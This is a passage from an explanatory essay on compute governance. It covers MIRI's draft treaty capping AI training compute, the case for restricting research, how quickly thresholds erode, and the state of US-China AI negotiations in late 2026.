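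MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

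The treaty would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s at 25% utilisation would take eight years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would be far too slow for a banned run.

| Rule | Training compute | Computing cost | What happens above it |
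|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | $22,000 | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.2 million | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | Duties to test, report and reduce risks |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | Duty to report |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $225 million | Duties to disclose and report |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.2 billion | Ban |

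Aguirre's ceiling would affect only the richest companies. MIRI's would also stop small ones such as Arcee, whose thirty employees used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Trinity Large. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because they expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 offers some precedent for a limit below what countries already have, since it made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

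A limit in one country would not delay AI development for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government currently wants such a treaty, and that it would sacrifice useful technology and America's lead.

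### Why some would restrict research too

A cap on the computing used for training leaves people free to look for methods that need less of it. Barnett, one of the treaty's lead authors, had found that even a very low cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

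They also worry about sudden improvements. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. A different approach to AI, of the kind Byrnes expects, could make the limits on large clusters almost irrelevant.

They call a ban on research "normally a bad idea" and accept it only because they think the treaty would fail without one. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, which they think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But that estimate is more convincing for today's methods than for unknown ones. If the next breakthrough came from neuroscience or from someone working alone, inspectors might not know whom to interview.

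Monitoring people also restricts freedom more than monitoring data centres does. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far governments can control talent. It is also hard to define which research a ban should cover, because a better training method may help a medical model as much as a general one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but deliberately leaves its scope open.

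### How quickly a threshold wears out

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the law bans runs above 10²⁴. The limit then has a tenfold margin of safety. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln r months

A tenfold margin lasts about 25 months if r is 3 and about 15 months if r is 6, the two rates estimated earlier for training. A hundredfold margin lasts twice as long. Cheaper chips don't shorten these times, because the limit is set in operations, but they let more people afford a run just below it.

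Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually reach ordinary computers. A top gaming card at 25% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year. If methods improve threefold a year, then in about six years such a card could produce, with a year of running, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If they improve sixfold a year, that would take three and a half years. Enforcing the limit would then mean monitoring people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

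These rates come from years in which thousands of researchers worked freely with more compute every year. A treaty that restricted both research and compute would presumably reduce them. A low cap might also prevent researchers from discovering some methods that work well only at larger scales, though 10²⁴ FLOP is already well above the scale at which the Transformer's advantage became obvious.

Reporting thresholds have a different problem. As methods improve, models below the threshold become more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But growing budgets also bring more developers above it, so a regulator that wants to watch only the leaders has a reason to raise it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, addresses this by calling for other measures of ability alongside compute.

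Some dangerous systems need little compute. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules can't reliably control small specialised models, or general models that people have already downloaded, and say other policies have to deal with these.

### Whether a head start is enough

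Defenders of compute governance reply that a limit can be useful even if it mainly delays the spread of a capability rather than preventing it. If the largest investors reach dangerous capabilities first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect, regulators can watch those few companies to learn which capabilities are likely to spread later. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the delay to build defences with its most powerful, best-regulated systems.

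Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always be possible. Making a biological weapon may remain much easier than protecting everyone from it. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time, for example while companies are still repairing software that an AI has learned to break into.

The head-start argument also supports reporting rules more than it supports a ban. If nobody is allowed to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, no leading developer can show what is coming, and many developers may reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. Under MIRI's treaty, the main source of warning would be the inspectors who monitor runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. They could lower the limits if models trained in that range became too capable.

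A treaty may become harder to sustain if chip production continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause at the frontier. Each can pay to monitor the other, and cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the pause. As compute grows, a secret project could reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These durations depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the model shows why a treaty might need to limit new chips as well as training.

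Existing chips create a similar risk. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips, under inspection, so that people could still use current AI. They concede that a government could then break the treaty openly and move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to react, but it would make the treaty much harder to accept.

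### Where negotiations stood in late 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit development. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, according to the government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

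On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip rule. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,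 Bessent says*, 2026). The chip controls remained in dispute.

The announced terms most resemble the first steps in MIRI's plan, which are measures to build trust and share information. None of the terms caps training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The companies' proposals are no further along. Anthropic's offer to pause along with its rivals depends on verification. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could provide that verification if they had access to computing records. But the two companies have not agreed on how much compute either may use, or on what would make them both stop.
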